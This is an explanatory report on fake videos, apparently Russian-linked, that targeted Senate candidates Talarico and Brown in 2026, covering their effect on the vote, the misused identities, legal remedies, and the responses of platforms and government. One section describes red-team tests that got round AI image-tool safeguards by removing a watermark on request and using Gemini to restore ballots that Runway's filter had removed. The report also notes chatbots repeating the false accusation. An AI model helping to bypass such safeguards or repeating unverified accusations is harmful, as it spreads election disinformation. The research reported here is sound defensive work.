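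Brandt argues that chatbots help a false story reach "a much broader audience" than a social media post could. That is possible, given how many people use Google, but there is no evidence that it happened here. Chatbot conversations are private, and as Sadeghi points out, they leave no post to flag and no engagement figures to analyse. Someone who asks whether Talarico has been accused of abuse has also probably already heard the accusation. The chatbot's answer then acts as confirmation, which may do more damage than another view on X but doesn't enlarge the audience. It is also unclear whether Storm-1516 intended this. John Mark Dougan told a Moscow roundtable in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI", but Brandt thinks the network may have benefited by accident.

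### The results in Ohio, Texas and Maine

An election result cannot show whether the Talarico video worked, contrary to what Shalev's Election Day headline said, because it doesn't show how people would have voted without the video.

In Ohio, CNN projected at 11:01 pm Eastern time that Brown had won. With 88 percent of the estimated vote counted, he led Jon Husted by 48.5 percent to 46.6, according to Stevenson. Talarico was 20 points ahead of Ken Paxton with 69 percent counted, which is consistent with the 60 percent share Radcliffe gives him. These are election-night counts, so the final margins may differ. Stevenson's list of the states Democrats had flipped by the time CNN called Ohio does not include Maine, where the clip about Troy Jackson had appeared six days before the vote.

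The Texas margin was too large for any plausible effect of the video to have threatened it. Ohio was close enough for a small effect to matter, but Brown's victory doesn't show that there was none. Without the video, he might have won by three points. He might also have won by less, if the fake annoyed some of his supporters into voting. A loss wouldn't have shown that the video had an effect, either. Unger wrote before the election that if Brown lost, Elon Musk would bear "a large share of the responsibility", and many people would have blamed the video for a defeat on equally thin evidence.

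Ohio polls allow a rough before-and-after comparison. On 29 October, Unger put Brown about 3 points ahead in most polls, and the pollsters had probably done most of their interviews before the video appeared. Brown's election-night lead was about one point smaller, but polls are far too imprecise to attribute that difference to the video. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the margin of error for a candidate's lead in a poll of 800 people is about seven points either way, and for the change in the lead between two such polls it is about ten. Each poll would need roughly 77,000 respondents to distinguish a one-point change from sampling error. Even then, another event that week could have caused the change.

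Several other factors could each have moved the result in Ohio or Texas by more than a point. *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio’s 2026 U.S. Senate election* (Zuckerman and Tobias, 2026) credits Brown's win to his emphasis on affordability. David Niven, the Cincinnati political scientist, told Stevenson that the biggest factor was a collapse in Trump's popularity. In Texas, Radcliffe points to moderate and college-educated Republicans who were uneasy about Paxton's scandals. According to *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (Cobler, 2026), the Texas race followed a bitter primary and was part of the country's most expensive set of Senate campaigns. *What James Talarico’s political shockwave means for Texas* (Ardary, 2026) notes that his win was one of a string of Democratic victories across the country.

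Comparing votes cast before and after the videos appeared would not show whether they changed votes. People who voted in Texas on 19 October cannot have been influenced by a video that appeared on the 20th, and Ohio had more than two weeks of such voters. But early voters differ from later ones, including in party loyalty, so the two groups would have voted differently anyway. Comparing Ohio and Texas with states that had no such video has a similar problem, because whoever chose the targets presumably picked important, competitive races.

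For a rough sense of scale, suppose that the Talarico video's 1.3 million views came from 650,000 people, and that one in ten of them was a Texan who still intended to vote. If one in a hundred of those 65,000 switched from Talarico to Paxton, Talarico would lose 650 votes and Paxton would gain 650. That would move the margin 1,300 votes toward Paxton, or less than 0.02 percentage points in an election with eight million votes. If all 650,000 viewers were Texans who had yet to vote, the same rate of switching would move it by about 0.16 points.

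The Ohio race is closer, and Grok's figure for the Brown allegation is higher, at 3 million views. Under the same assumptions, 150,000 Ohioans who had yet to vote would have seen it. In an election with four million votes, about a quarter of those 150,000 would have had to switch to Husted to erase Brown's 1.9-point lead. That would be an extraordinary rate, especially as many of them probably never intended to vote for Brown. The inputs are guesses, but they would have to be very wrong before either video could plausibly have decided a race. The calculation also leaves out people who stayed at home because of the accusation, although each of them would change the margin by only one vote, compared with two for each person who switched.

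### What research on the 2016 campaign found

The share of viewers who change their vote is the hardest of these numbers to guess. The best-known study of a Russian campaign on social media is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis, Zilinsky and colleagues, 2023), published in *Nature Communications*. It surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during the 2016 campaign and linked their answers to the posts each person could have seen from the Internet Research Agency's fake accounts. People with more exposure did not change their attitudes or voting choices in a meaningfully different way from people with less.

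One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, which was concentrated among people who identified strongly as Republicans. Posts from American news media and politicians far outnumbered the Russian ones in people's feeds. Exposure to the 2026 videos was probably concentrated among strong Republicans too, since few people who follow an account called Liberal Tear Creator are likely to have been undecided about Talarico.

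The rest of the study is less useful for judging the October videos. The agency's accounts posted political material steadily for months, and the researchers measured how total exposure related to opinion. They did not test the effect of seeing one shocking accusation about a candidate a week before an election. A survey of this size could also miss an effect of a few tenths of a point, enough to decide a very close race. And because the researchers did not assign exposure at random, other differences between the groups could have hidden an effect.

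Unlike most political posts, the Talarico and Brown videos presented invented evidence of a serious crime rather than an argument about policy. A voter can accept a good argument about taxes and still vote for the same candidate, but someone who believes that a candidate assaulted a child may well refuse to. The videos could therefore have a much larger effect than an ordinary post on each person who believed them, even if very few people did.

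To test directly whether such a video changes votes, researchers would have to show the false accusation to some randomly chosen voters shortly before an election, withhold it from others, and compare how they voted. No ethics board should approve that with a real candidate. Researchers could invent a candidate instead, but voters would have no existing loyalty to him, and Brown's three terms in the Senate were probably part of why some Ohioans dismissed the video.

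## The people whose identities were taken

In late October 2026, Haya Akbik and Zyon Lewis each had to tell reporters that they had not accused a Senate candidate of sexual assault. Akbik interned for Sherrod Brown several years ago, and the fake Cleveland newscast attached her name and photograph to a false allegation against him. In the AP story carried by MPR News, she objected that her reputation was "making this allegation" and said the lie harmed Brown too. She said the video showed why Congress should regulate "AI slop on the internet".

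Lewis spoke to Lead Stories by phone on 21 October, the day after the Talarico video appeared. He had watched it and thought it was "very bad AI". Lead Stories asked whether Talarico had ever sexually abused him. "Not even close," Lewis said. He remembered Talarico as a great teacher who had never behaved strangely towards him or, as far as he had seen, any other pupil.

His answer to that question did more to refute the accusation than his comment on the video. If Lewis had said only that he was not the man on screen, a suspicious viewer could have thought someone else was describing Lewis's real experience. To rule that out, he had to tell a reporter, for publication, whether a teacher had abused him as a child.

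Akbik could deny only the claims attributed to her, and the newscast also shows other former members of Brown's staff. The fabricated newscast is the only known source for any of the supposed accusations, so there is no reason to believe the rest of the story, even without a denial from each of them. Neither Akbik nor Lewis appears to have commented publicly since the election.

The television stations also disputed the fake videos that used their names. Kim Petry, the general manager of WABI in Maine, confirmed that the Troy Jackson clip was fabricated and urged viewers to check WABI's reporting on its website and official accounts, according to Lead Stories. YAC News reported that WOIO in Cleveland had rejected the claims in the video that used its name.

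### Four kinds of misuse

| Whose identity | What was real | What was false |
|---|---|---|
| Haya Akbik | Her name, her photograph and her time as Brown's intern | The claims attributed to her |
| Zyon Lewis | His name and his school years with Talarico | The speaking figure and its accusation |
| The WOIO anchor | Footage of her at work | The voice that reads the allegation |
| WOIO and WABI | Their names and on-screen branding | The reports |

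Akbik's case required the least technology. Anyone with a photograph of her and a record of her internship could have done the same in a printed leaflet, and an AI detector would find nothing wrong with a genuine photograph. Lewis lost more control over his identity, because viewers saw a figure that seemed to be him describing an assault. The anchor appears as a reporter, not as a witness, so viewers who later learned that the story was false might think she had broadcast it carelessly. They may also start to doubt her station's genuine reports.

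A human actor can also take someone's identity, as happened to Matthew Metro in the 2024 Walz video. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists that video as a "purported viral deepfake", with an editors' note that it was an impersonation made without AI. The difference probably mattered little to Metro, but it matters more in law because some statutes and bills cover only computer-generated likenesses.

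### Why use real people at all

Most people would first check an accuser by looking up the name, and a real person's name passes that check. An invented accuser is more likely to fail it. For example, CBS News found no official record of a 2024 accuser who was supposedly an exchange student from Kazakhstan.

The next check is to ask the person whose identity was used, which is possible when that person is real. The username made the X account look like Lewis's own, but it also identified Lewis, who could expose the account as fake.

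Both denials took a little over a day to reach the public. Lead Stories saved a copy of Lewis's Facebook page at 6:58 pm UTC on 21 October, so its fact-check came out at least 27 hours and 48 minutes after the first post. The AP published its report about 29 hours after the Brown video appeared. The subject of the accusations may have contributed to the delay, because journalists are usually careful about approaching or naming people who say they were sexually assaulted. A responsible editor might want more than a social media post before calling one.

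Ordinary voters could hardly make the second check themselves. Few would message a stranger to ask about an assault, and it would be bad if thousands did. Until a reporter published the answer, voters had only the first check, which both names passed.

### Suing an unknown author abroad

Defamation is the obvious claim. The claimant must show that someone made a false statement of fact about them to another person, that it damaged their reputation, and that the person who made it was at fault. Because Brown and Talarico are public figures, they would have to prove that the makers knew the accusations were false or recklessly ignored that possibility, which should be easy against people who invented them.

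As private individuals, Akbik and Lewis would normally have to prove only negligence, but a court might ask how the videos damaged their reputations, since they present the two as victims of assault, which is nothing to be ashamed of. Their best answer is that a false accusation makes its supposed author look like a liar. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the US Supreme Court accepted that an invented quotation can injure the person it is attributed to. The argument is strongest for viewers who heard that the allegation was false but not that Akbik never made it.

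She might also have a claim for false light, which covers highly offensive false publicity about a person even if it does not lower anyone's opinion of them. The Ohio Supreme Court recognised this claim in 2007, but the Texas Supreme Court rejected it in 1994. If Ohio law governed Akbik's case and Texas law governed Lewis's, she could sue for false light but he could not, even though the Talarico video misused his identity more thoroughly.

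Either of them would first have to find out whom to sue. They would usually file against an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order the platform to hand over the account's login records. Texas also allows some disclosure before a lawsuit, but its Supreme Court held in 2014 that a judge can order this only if the court has jurisdiction over the anonymous writer. That is hard to establish when nobody knows which country the writer is in. Both states generally give people one year to sue for defamation, so the deadline for claims over the original posts is in October 2027.

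The records might lead only to a rented server and a false name. If they led to somebody in Russia, the case would probably stall, because in 2003 Russia stopped cooperating with American courts in civil matters. Akbik or Lewis could still win a default judgment, which a court grants when the defendant doesn't respond. The judgment would put on record that the accusation was false, but they would be unlikely to collect any money.

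If Akbik proved that Russian military intelligence had ordered the video, the proof would help to shield the Russian state from her defamation claim. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act has an exception that lets people sue foreign governments over some injuries in the United States, but the exception expressly excludes libel and slander. She could still try to sue the individuals who made the video.

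### What Section 230 protects

X is much easier to find than the people who made the videos, but Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, is an obstacle to suing X for defamation. The law bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of something another person supplied, generally even when the service knew about the post and left it up.

The law protects users as well as companies, so an account that only reposted the Talarico video would have a good defence. Someone who adds an accusation in their own words has a weaker one. @ROYALMRBADNEWS wrote the false allegation against Brown above its copy of the video, but if it pasted that text from an earlier post, it could argue that the words were someone else's. No accuser is named in the caption Lead Stories reproduces, so Brown, rather than Akbik, would have a claim over those words.

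It is less clear whether Section 230 protects AI-written answers, such as the one in which Google's AI Overview repeated the claim about Talarico. Google's own system generates that text, so it is harder to argue that someone else supplied it. Justice Neil Gorsuch raised this possibility during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, but his remark was not a ruling. Lewis would also need an AI answer that said something damaging about him, and Talarico would have to prove that Google knew the claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

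Section 230's exception for intellectual property might help the WOIO anchor. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), a Philadelphia news anchor sued after companies used her photograph in online advertisements without permission. The federal appeals court for the region allowed her claim against Facebook under Pennsylvania's right of publicity, a right to control the commercial use of one's identity. A court in California had earlier limited the exception to federal intellectual property law. The WOIO anchor would have to persuade a court to follow *Hepp* and then to treat a political smear as a commercial use of her image, though the second argument seems weak.

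Copyright gives WOIO a more practical option. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, platforms are protected from copyright claims over their users' posts only if they act quickly on valid removal notices. The Brown clip copies WOIO's broadcast, so whoever owns that footage could send a notice without identifying the forger or proving that the allegation is false. Akbik could send a notice only if she owned the copyright in the photograph of her, and that copyright usually belongs to the photographer.

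Lewis might own the rights to his selfies, but he would have to show that the generated video copied one of them closely enough to infringe. The crude newscast is therefore easier to remove through a copyright claim than the deepfake, even though the deepfake took far more from the person it imitated. Copyright owners also have to identify each copy of a video in a notice, and new copies can appear faster than owners find them.

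### Laws written for deepfakes

The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, does not cover the October videos, even though they contain an accusation of sexual assault. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and since 19 May 2026 it has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It applies based on what an image shows, and the videos show a man talking, a news anchor and photographs of former staff. If the forgers had generated a sexual image of Akbik, she would have had a much faster remedy than she has for a false allegation in her name.

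The NO FAKES bill, which its sponsors reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, comes closer. That version would give everyone a federal right over realistic computer-generated copies of their voice or appearance. People could ask platforms to remove such copies and subpoena the platforms for the uploader's identity. Lewis would have a strong claim if the figure in the video was recognisably him. The anchor might also have one, because the makers used her real image to create a false performance. Akbik would probably have none, since a genuine photograph beside invented words is not a digital copy of her. Metro, whom an actor impersonated, would probably have none either.

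Congress has also considered the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that the bill was still in committee and would ban knowingly using AI-generated audio or video of a federal candidate to deceive voters. As described, the bill would not cover either October video, because neither shows an AI-generated Brown or Talarico. It would better fit the Senate Republicans' ad from March. After that ad came out, Public Citizen's *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections* argued that voters have "no realistic way" to recognise such fakes. The advocacy group said it was working with state legislators in the absence of federal regulation.

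Texas already bans election deepfakes in the 30 days before a vote. The statute defines a deepfake as a video, made to deceive, that appears to show a real person doing something that did not happen. That person does not have to be the candidate, so a fake Lewis speaking to the camera should qualify. The definition does not mention AI, so using an actor instead would not exempt a forger. The offence is meant to protect elections, but it gives Lewis no right to compensation.

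Zelly Martin, a communication researcher at the University of Tampa, said that by the time such a short window opens, "a lot of the damage is already going to have been done" (Tuquero, 2026, *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions*). That criticism applies well to the American attack ads of the spring and summer, but the law also did not deter the makers of the Talarico video, who published it inside the window.

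An older Texas law fits what happened to Lewis better. Since 2009 it has been a crime to use another person's name or persona on a social networking site without consent and with intent to harm someone. Creating a page or posting messages in that person's name can be a felony, punishable by two to ten years in prison. Whoever ran @Zyon_Lewis_5 appears to have done that. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the video was AI-generated or that it appeared within 30 days of an election, and the person the account's operator meant to harm could be Talarico rather than Lewis.

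Ohio offers less protection, since at the end of 2025 it had no law specifically against election deepfakes, although legislators had introduced bills. It once had a broad ban on knowingly false statements about candidates, which would have fit the Brown video well, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 2016 as a violation of free speech. A rule requiring labels on AI-generated political material would have done little to protect Akbik, because people who hide their identity and invent a newscast are unlikely to label it truthfully.

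Some states have instead put duties on technology companies, with mixed results. In August 2025 a federal judge ruled that Section 230 prevented California from forcing large platforms to block deceptive election deepfakes, in a case involving X. Another California law, described in Loyola University Chicago's *Synthetic Media, Real Harm*, requires providers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users to offer a tool for detecting altered content. Such a tool might have helped Lewis prove his point sooner if the forgers had used a large commercial generator, but it would have helped less if they had used software on their own server, as the US Treasury alleged a Moscow think tank did in 2024.

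Prosecutors have previously charged Russians with stealing Americans' identities for an influence operation. In February 2018, a federal grand jury indicted thirteen Russians and three companies, including the Internet Research Agency, Storm-1516's suspected predecessor. Some of the charges were for allegedly using real Americans' personal details to open bank and PayPal accounts. None of the Russians charged came to the United States to stand trial, and Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens.

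## How X, AI companies and the US government responded

X removed the first posts of both videos and suspended the accounts behind them, but other users' copies stayed online. It suspended the Talarico account after about a day, according to Jessica Brandt's article for the Council on Foreign Relations. It took at most about 29 hours to act on the Brown video, judging by the AP's report of the removals on the evening of 27 October.

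A copy of the Brown video that @ROYALMRBADNEWS had posted was still on X 37 hours later, when Lead Stories archived it at 3:35 pm UTC on 28 October. X had removed the original at least 15 hours before that, so it already knew about the video. The AP was also still finding copies that day.

Removing the first post does little once people have uploaded copies. When X deletes a post, its reposts disappear too, but a video that someone has downloaded and uploaded again is a separate post, which stays up until X finds it. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans* (2026), citing NBC News, reports that a single Talarico post drew more than 1.3 million views. Brandt gives 850,000 views for the original's first day. If the original gained few views after that, the post with 1.3 million was a copy that drew a larger audience.

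Platforms can search for copies of a video automatically by reducing it to a digital fingerprint, which changes little when someone compresses the file, and comparing that with the fingerprints of other uploads. Cropping or mirroring the picture can defeat simple versions of this method. The Brown video opens with genuine WOIO footage, so a filter that accepted loose matches might also block the real newscast. It is not publicly known whether X tried fingerprinting. If it did, it missed at least one copy or chose to leave it up.

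The outcome of any request by WABI to remove the Troy Jackson clip is not public either.

### The rules X cited

X suspended the accounts for violating its rules, according to the AP, but the AP story does not specify which rules. On 14 October, six days before the Talarico video appeared, X had described its approach to the midterms and announced that it had suspended more than 13,000 accounts belonging to three suspected influence operations linked to Iran, Russia and China. X called its Authenticity Policy "particularly important to this work" (Sunil, 2026, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*). X uses this policy against spam networks and influence operations, so it would fit an account that impersonated Zyon Lewis and the bots that promoted it.

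X's election rules are narrower. According to Dominican Republic Post's *X suspends 13,000 accounts, alleging foreign influence ahead of US midterms* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report, they prohibit misleading information about how, when or where to vote, attempts to suppress turnout, and voter intimidation. A false accusation against a candidate doesn't fall into any of these categories. So a Russian operator posing as Lewis would break X's rules, but an American who believed the video and uploaded a copy might not. This could explain why copies stayed up, although X may have missed them.

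There is a reasonable argument for rules of this kind, because a platform that removes accusations that seem false will sometimes remove true ones, and its staff are badly placed to investigate an alleged assault. But X could recognise this video as a copy of one it had already removed as inauthentic without judging whether Talarico had assaulted anyone.

Such accounts are hard to find in advance. @Zyon_Lewis_5 had existed since September and survived the sweep X announced on 14 October. Investigators have little evidence to go on when an account has not yet posted anything suspicious. Sunil notes that X did not break down the 13,000 accounts by country, so outsiders cannot tell how many were Russian or whether any belonged to Storm-1516.

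### Community Notes and Grok

X's main alternative to removal is Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write corrections and rate each other's. Users can request a note by reporting a post under "civic integrity", and X may add its own labels in urgent cases. A note becomes visible to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. X's published method estimates the rating that user u gives note n as:

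r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generously the user tends to rate notes, and iₙ is how helpful the note is regardless of viewpoint. The last term measures how well the note matches the user's viewpoint, which the program infers from past ratings. If only left-leaning users like a note, the program attributes their ratings mostly to the last term and gives the note a low iₙ. A note typically needs an iₙ of at least 0.40 to appear.

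A correction defending Brown or Talarico would therefore have needed support from some people who normally disagree with Democrats. This requirement makes it hard for either party to attach its own talking points to posts, but gathering the ratings takes time. Contributors can also attach a note to the video itself, and X then tries to show the note on other posts with the same video, whereas removing a single post leaves the other copies up.

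X publishes its Community Notes data, so a researcher could check whether either video received a note and how long the note took to appear. Nobody appears to have published such a check.

Grok, X's chatbot, could also correct the story, but only for people who asked. Unger's own quotations don't support his claim that Grok "promotes" the allegation against Brown even though it recognises it as false. Grok told him that the story was fabricated and that it does not post corrections on its own. Failing to volunteer a correction is not promotion, and Unger gives no example of Grok presenting the allegation as true.

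NewsGuard's test of the Talarico claim doesn't support the charge either, since Brandt names only Google and Microsoft tools as repeating it.

Unger has a better case against X's feed, which shows people posts they have not asked for. The ranking code that X published in January 2026 uses a model adapted from Grok's design but separate from the chatbot. The model predicts how likely a user is to like, reply to or repost each post, and the feed ranks posts by a weighted sum of those predictions. A shocking accusation can therefore rank highly whether or not it is true. The feed plausibly spread the Brown video, but confirming this would require X's data on how viewers came across it.

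### What the AI companies did

In September 2026, Google and Microsoft both announced safeguards for the midterms. Microsoft acknowledged then that election information "changes quickly and can be incomplete, contested, or stripped of essential context", according to Brandt. But the morning after the Talarico video appeared, both companies' products repeated the false claim. Neither company answered NewsGuard's questions about it.

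In 2024, Google made Gemini decline many election questions. A similar rule would have prevented the error if it covered questions about a candidate's alleged misconduct, but it would also have blocked accurate answers. Brandt's proposal that chatbots warn users when they have few reliable sources would preserve more of those answers.

AI companies can also look for propagandists among their own users. In early October, OpenAI reported that it had stopped two operations that used ChatGPT, one Russian and one Iranian. Ahmed writes that the Iranian operatives tried to place almost 100 invented news stories, attributed to seven made-up reporters, in outlets around the world. OpenAI could detect this partly because the operatives had to send their requests through its service. It could not see the requests of someone who ran a downloaded model on their own server.

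No company appears to have said whether its tools were used to make the fake Lewis or the voice in the Brown video. Unger cites a French book, *Le Plan Poutine*, in which a former employee of the Social Design Agency, a Russian propaganda contractor, calls Grok the best tool for swapping politicians' faces. The remark dates from July 2025 and concerns a different organisation, so it is very weak evidence about who made the October videos or which tools they used.

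The Brennan Center's tests, which ran from February to August 2026, give a better idea of how easily someone could make such material with ordinary commercial tools. Ahmed, who worked on the study, reports that every tool tested produced convincing false election content, including a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a fictitious raid on a voter registration drive, and an official-looking federal memo about millions of ineligible voters.

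The team repeated its image prompts in October, with mixed results:

| Product | Earlier result | October result |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasionally made realistic fakes | Made cartoons instead |
| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its images | No longer did so |
| Meta AI | Refused in April to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |

The team also found ways around refusals. One version of ChatGPT added a "fictional" watermark to a fake Homeland Security memo and refused to remove it, but the faster version removed it on request. OpenAI has since closed that gap. When the team asked Runway, an AI image and video company, for a picture of ballot tampering, its tool replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. Gemini then put the ballots back. Each tool handled only part of the task, so Runway's safeguard did not prevent the final image.

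Most of the chatbots also failed to recognise fakes. The chatbots still missed AI-generated images when the Brennan Center tested them again after California's law on detection tools took effect. A company can comply with the law by putting its detector on a separate web page, which does not help someone who asks the chatbot.

These tests do not show how the tools would have handled the October videos. The prompts Ahmed describes concern ballots, officials and voting, whereas the fake Lewis is a private person talking to a camera. A filter that blocks pictures of election fraud would probably allow that. The script might trigger a filter if the forger typed it into the same tool, but the forger could write it elsewhere and upload a finished recording. Ahmed quotes a Grok reply that election disinformation "isn't listed in disallowed activities", but a chatbot's description of its own rules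 is not reliable evidence of them.

### No public attribution from Washington

In 2024, US intelligence officials blamed Russia for the Walz video at a press briefing within six days, Michigan Public reported. Such briefings were routine that autumn. Roll Call's *US officials expect foreign meddling to last past Election Day* (2024) describes another, on the risk that foreign governments would cast doubt on the result after the polls closed. The government responded faster to a fake video of ballots being destroyed in Pennsylvania. The FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) jointly attributed it to Russia on 25 October 2024, one day after it spread online.

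No federal agency appears to have publicly attributed either of the October 2026 videos. The public learned that intelligence agencies had found a Russian campaign against Democrats from Mark Warner and Jim Himes, who described a classified briefing. According to Landay, they had requested the briefing from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House and ODNI did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about their remarks. Both men said they had better access to intelligence under Clayton, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*.

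US agencies were therefore still collecting information about Russia and sharing it with Congress, but they no longer explained particular fakes to voters. That left two Democrats to do so, and many Republicans would have suspected them of protecting their own party. The 2024 statement had a similar weakness, because it came from a Democratic administration and helped the Democratic candidate. Republican voters would probably have found an attribution from the Trump administration in 2026 more convincing, because it would have gone against the Republican Party's interest.

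The administration had by then closed or reduced several offices that did this work.

| Office | Its role | What changed | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | Investigated covert foreign influence | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it in February 2025 | To free resources and prevent political abuse of prosecutions |
| CISA's election work | Helped election offices with security and corrected false claims | CISA put staff on leave and cut funding in early 2025 | The agency had strayed from its core mission |
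| State Department office on foreign disinformation | Tracked foreign propaganda | Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed it in April 2025 | Rubio said it had censored Americans |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center | Coordinated intelligence on influence operations | Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced its dismantling in August 2025 | It was redundant, and the previous administration had used it to justify suppressing speech |

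Gabbard's office planned to move the centre's core functions elsewhere in the government, and the October briefing suggests that the analysts' work continued. But the centre had also brought agencies together to decide when to warn a target or the public. Without one office responsible for that decision, agencies can more easily stay silent.

The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) argues that the administration has weakened its ability to detect and disrupt such operations by dismantling these centres and losing their experts. CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election security* reports that the government has cut thousands of workers whose jobs included election security. Most of them presumably did not analyse fake videos, so this figure overstates the loss of staff who would handle cases like these.

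Much of CISA's election work concerned cyberattacks and physical threats to election offices. The funding it ended included support for a network through which those offices shared warnings. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, called on CISA to be open about its decisions and began helping election experts identify the gaps. In the Brennan Center's 2026 survey, broad majorities of local election officials wanted the government to restore the services it had offered. Losing this support could matter a great deal in a cyberattack, but restoring the network would have done little about a fake newscast on X.

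The administration's free speech argument is a serious objection to officials urging platforms to remove posts, because a company may comply out of fear and the officials may be wrong about the post. It does not apply to a public statement that Russia made a video, which removes no one's post. The government could have attributed the October videos without asking X to do anything.

*AI and Elections*, by the free-market think tank R Street, argues against relying on the government for a different reason, which is that voters withstood deepfakes in 2024 by staying sceptical and should do the same in 2026. However, officials also warned voters about the Walz and Pennsylvania videos in 2024, so that election can't show how well scepticism works alone. General suspicion of accusations in online videos would also hurt people who make true accusations.

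Federal warnings might have come too late to change much. If officials had again taken six days, they would have attributed the Talarico video on 26 October and the Brown video on 1 November, two days before the election. Fact-checkers had debunked both long before then. But officials could have added intercepted messages or other secret evidence to the researchers' circumstantial case. This would have helped more with the Brown video, because its link to Storm-1516 is weaker.

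The administration kept some role in election defence. In late September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered military cyber and intelligence agencies to prioritise it, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Hegseth orders cyber, intelligence agencies to prioritize election defense*. Such agencies can act without telling voters. US Cyber Command cut off the Internet Research Agency's internet access during the 2018 midterms, but this became public only months later. A similar operation against Storm-1516 could have taken place in 2026, though there is no public evidence of one.

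State officials saw less help from Washington. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weakening cooperation between the federal government, states and industry. *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates* (Johnson, 2026) reports that states had begun building these networks by July. Some no longer trusted federal directives and feared criminal investigations if they ignored them. State networks can pass on warnings but cannot intercept Russian communications, so they would still depend on federal agencies or outside researchers for attribution.

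### The campaigns and the fact-checkers

JT Ennis, a spokesperson for Talarico's campaign, responded to the video by telling the AP that "the most powerful people in the world" were slandering Talarico with deepfakes and foreign bots to protect a corrupt system. This suggests a link between the video and Talarico's wealthy opponents in the United States, but no published evidence supports one. In 2024, a Harris-Walz campaign spokesperson named Vladimir Putin directly and had an intelligence assessment to support the claim. The AP story carried by MPR News includes no reply from Brown's campaign.

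A campaign that publicly denies an accusation can introduce it to voters who had never heard of it, but staying silent leaves it unanswered for those who had. The Talarico video was already spreading quickly and the chatbots had picked it up, so a public denial probably did his campaign little harm. Undecided voters still had reason to discount a campaign's word about its own candidate.

Fact-checkers had more credibility on this point and did most of the useful investigating. They found Lewis, located the original WOIO broadcast and checked with WABI. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Lead Stories had also joined the AP and five other newsrooms in a project to track false claims about the midterms. Sharing the work makes sense because there were many claims to check. In the same weekly roundup as the Brown and Jackson clips, Lead Stories debunked a fake post in which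 Trump declared victory and a story about Pennsylvania election workers destroying ballots. The ballot story came from a Facebook page listed as a comedian's, but spread to other platforms without that disclaimer.

A fact-check is attached to a post on X only if someone cites it in a Community Note and enough people with different views approve the note. Otherwise, readers have to look for it themselves. The Talarico fact-check was online about a day after the video, around the time X suspended the first account, but anyone who found a copy later could still watch it without seeing the correction.
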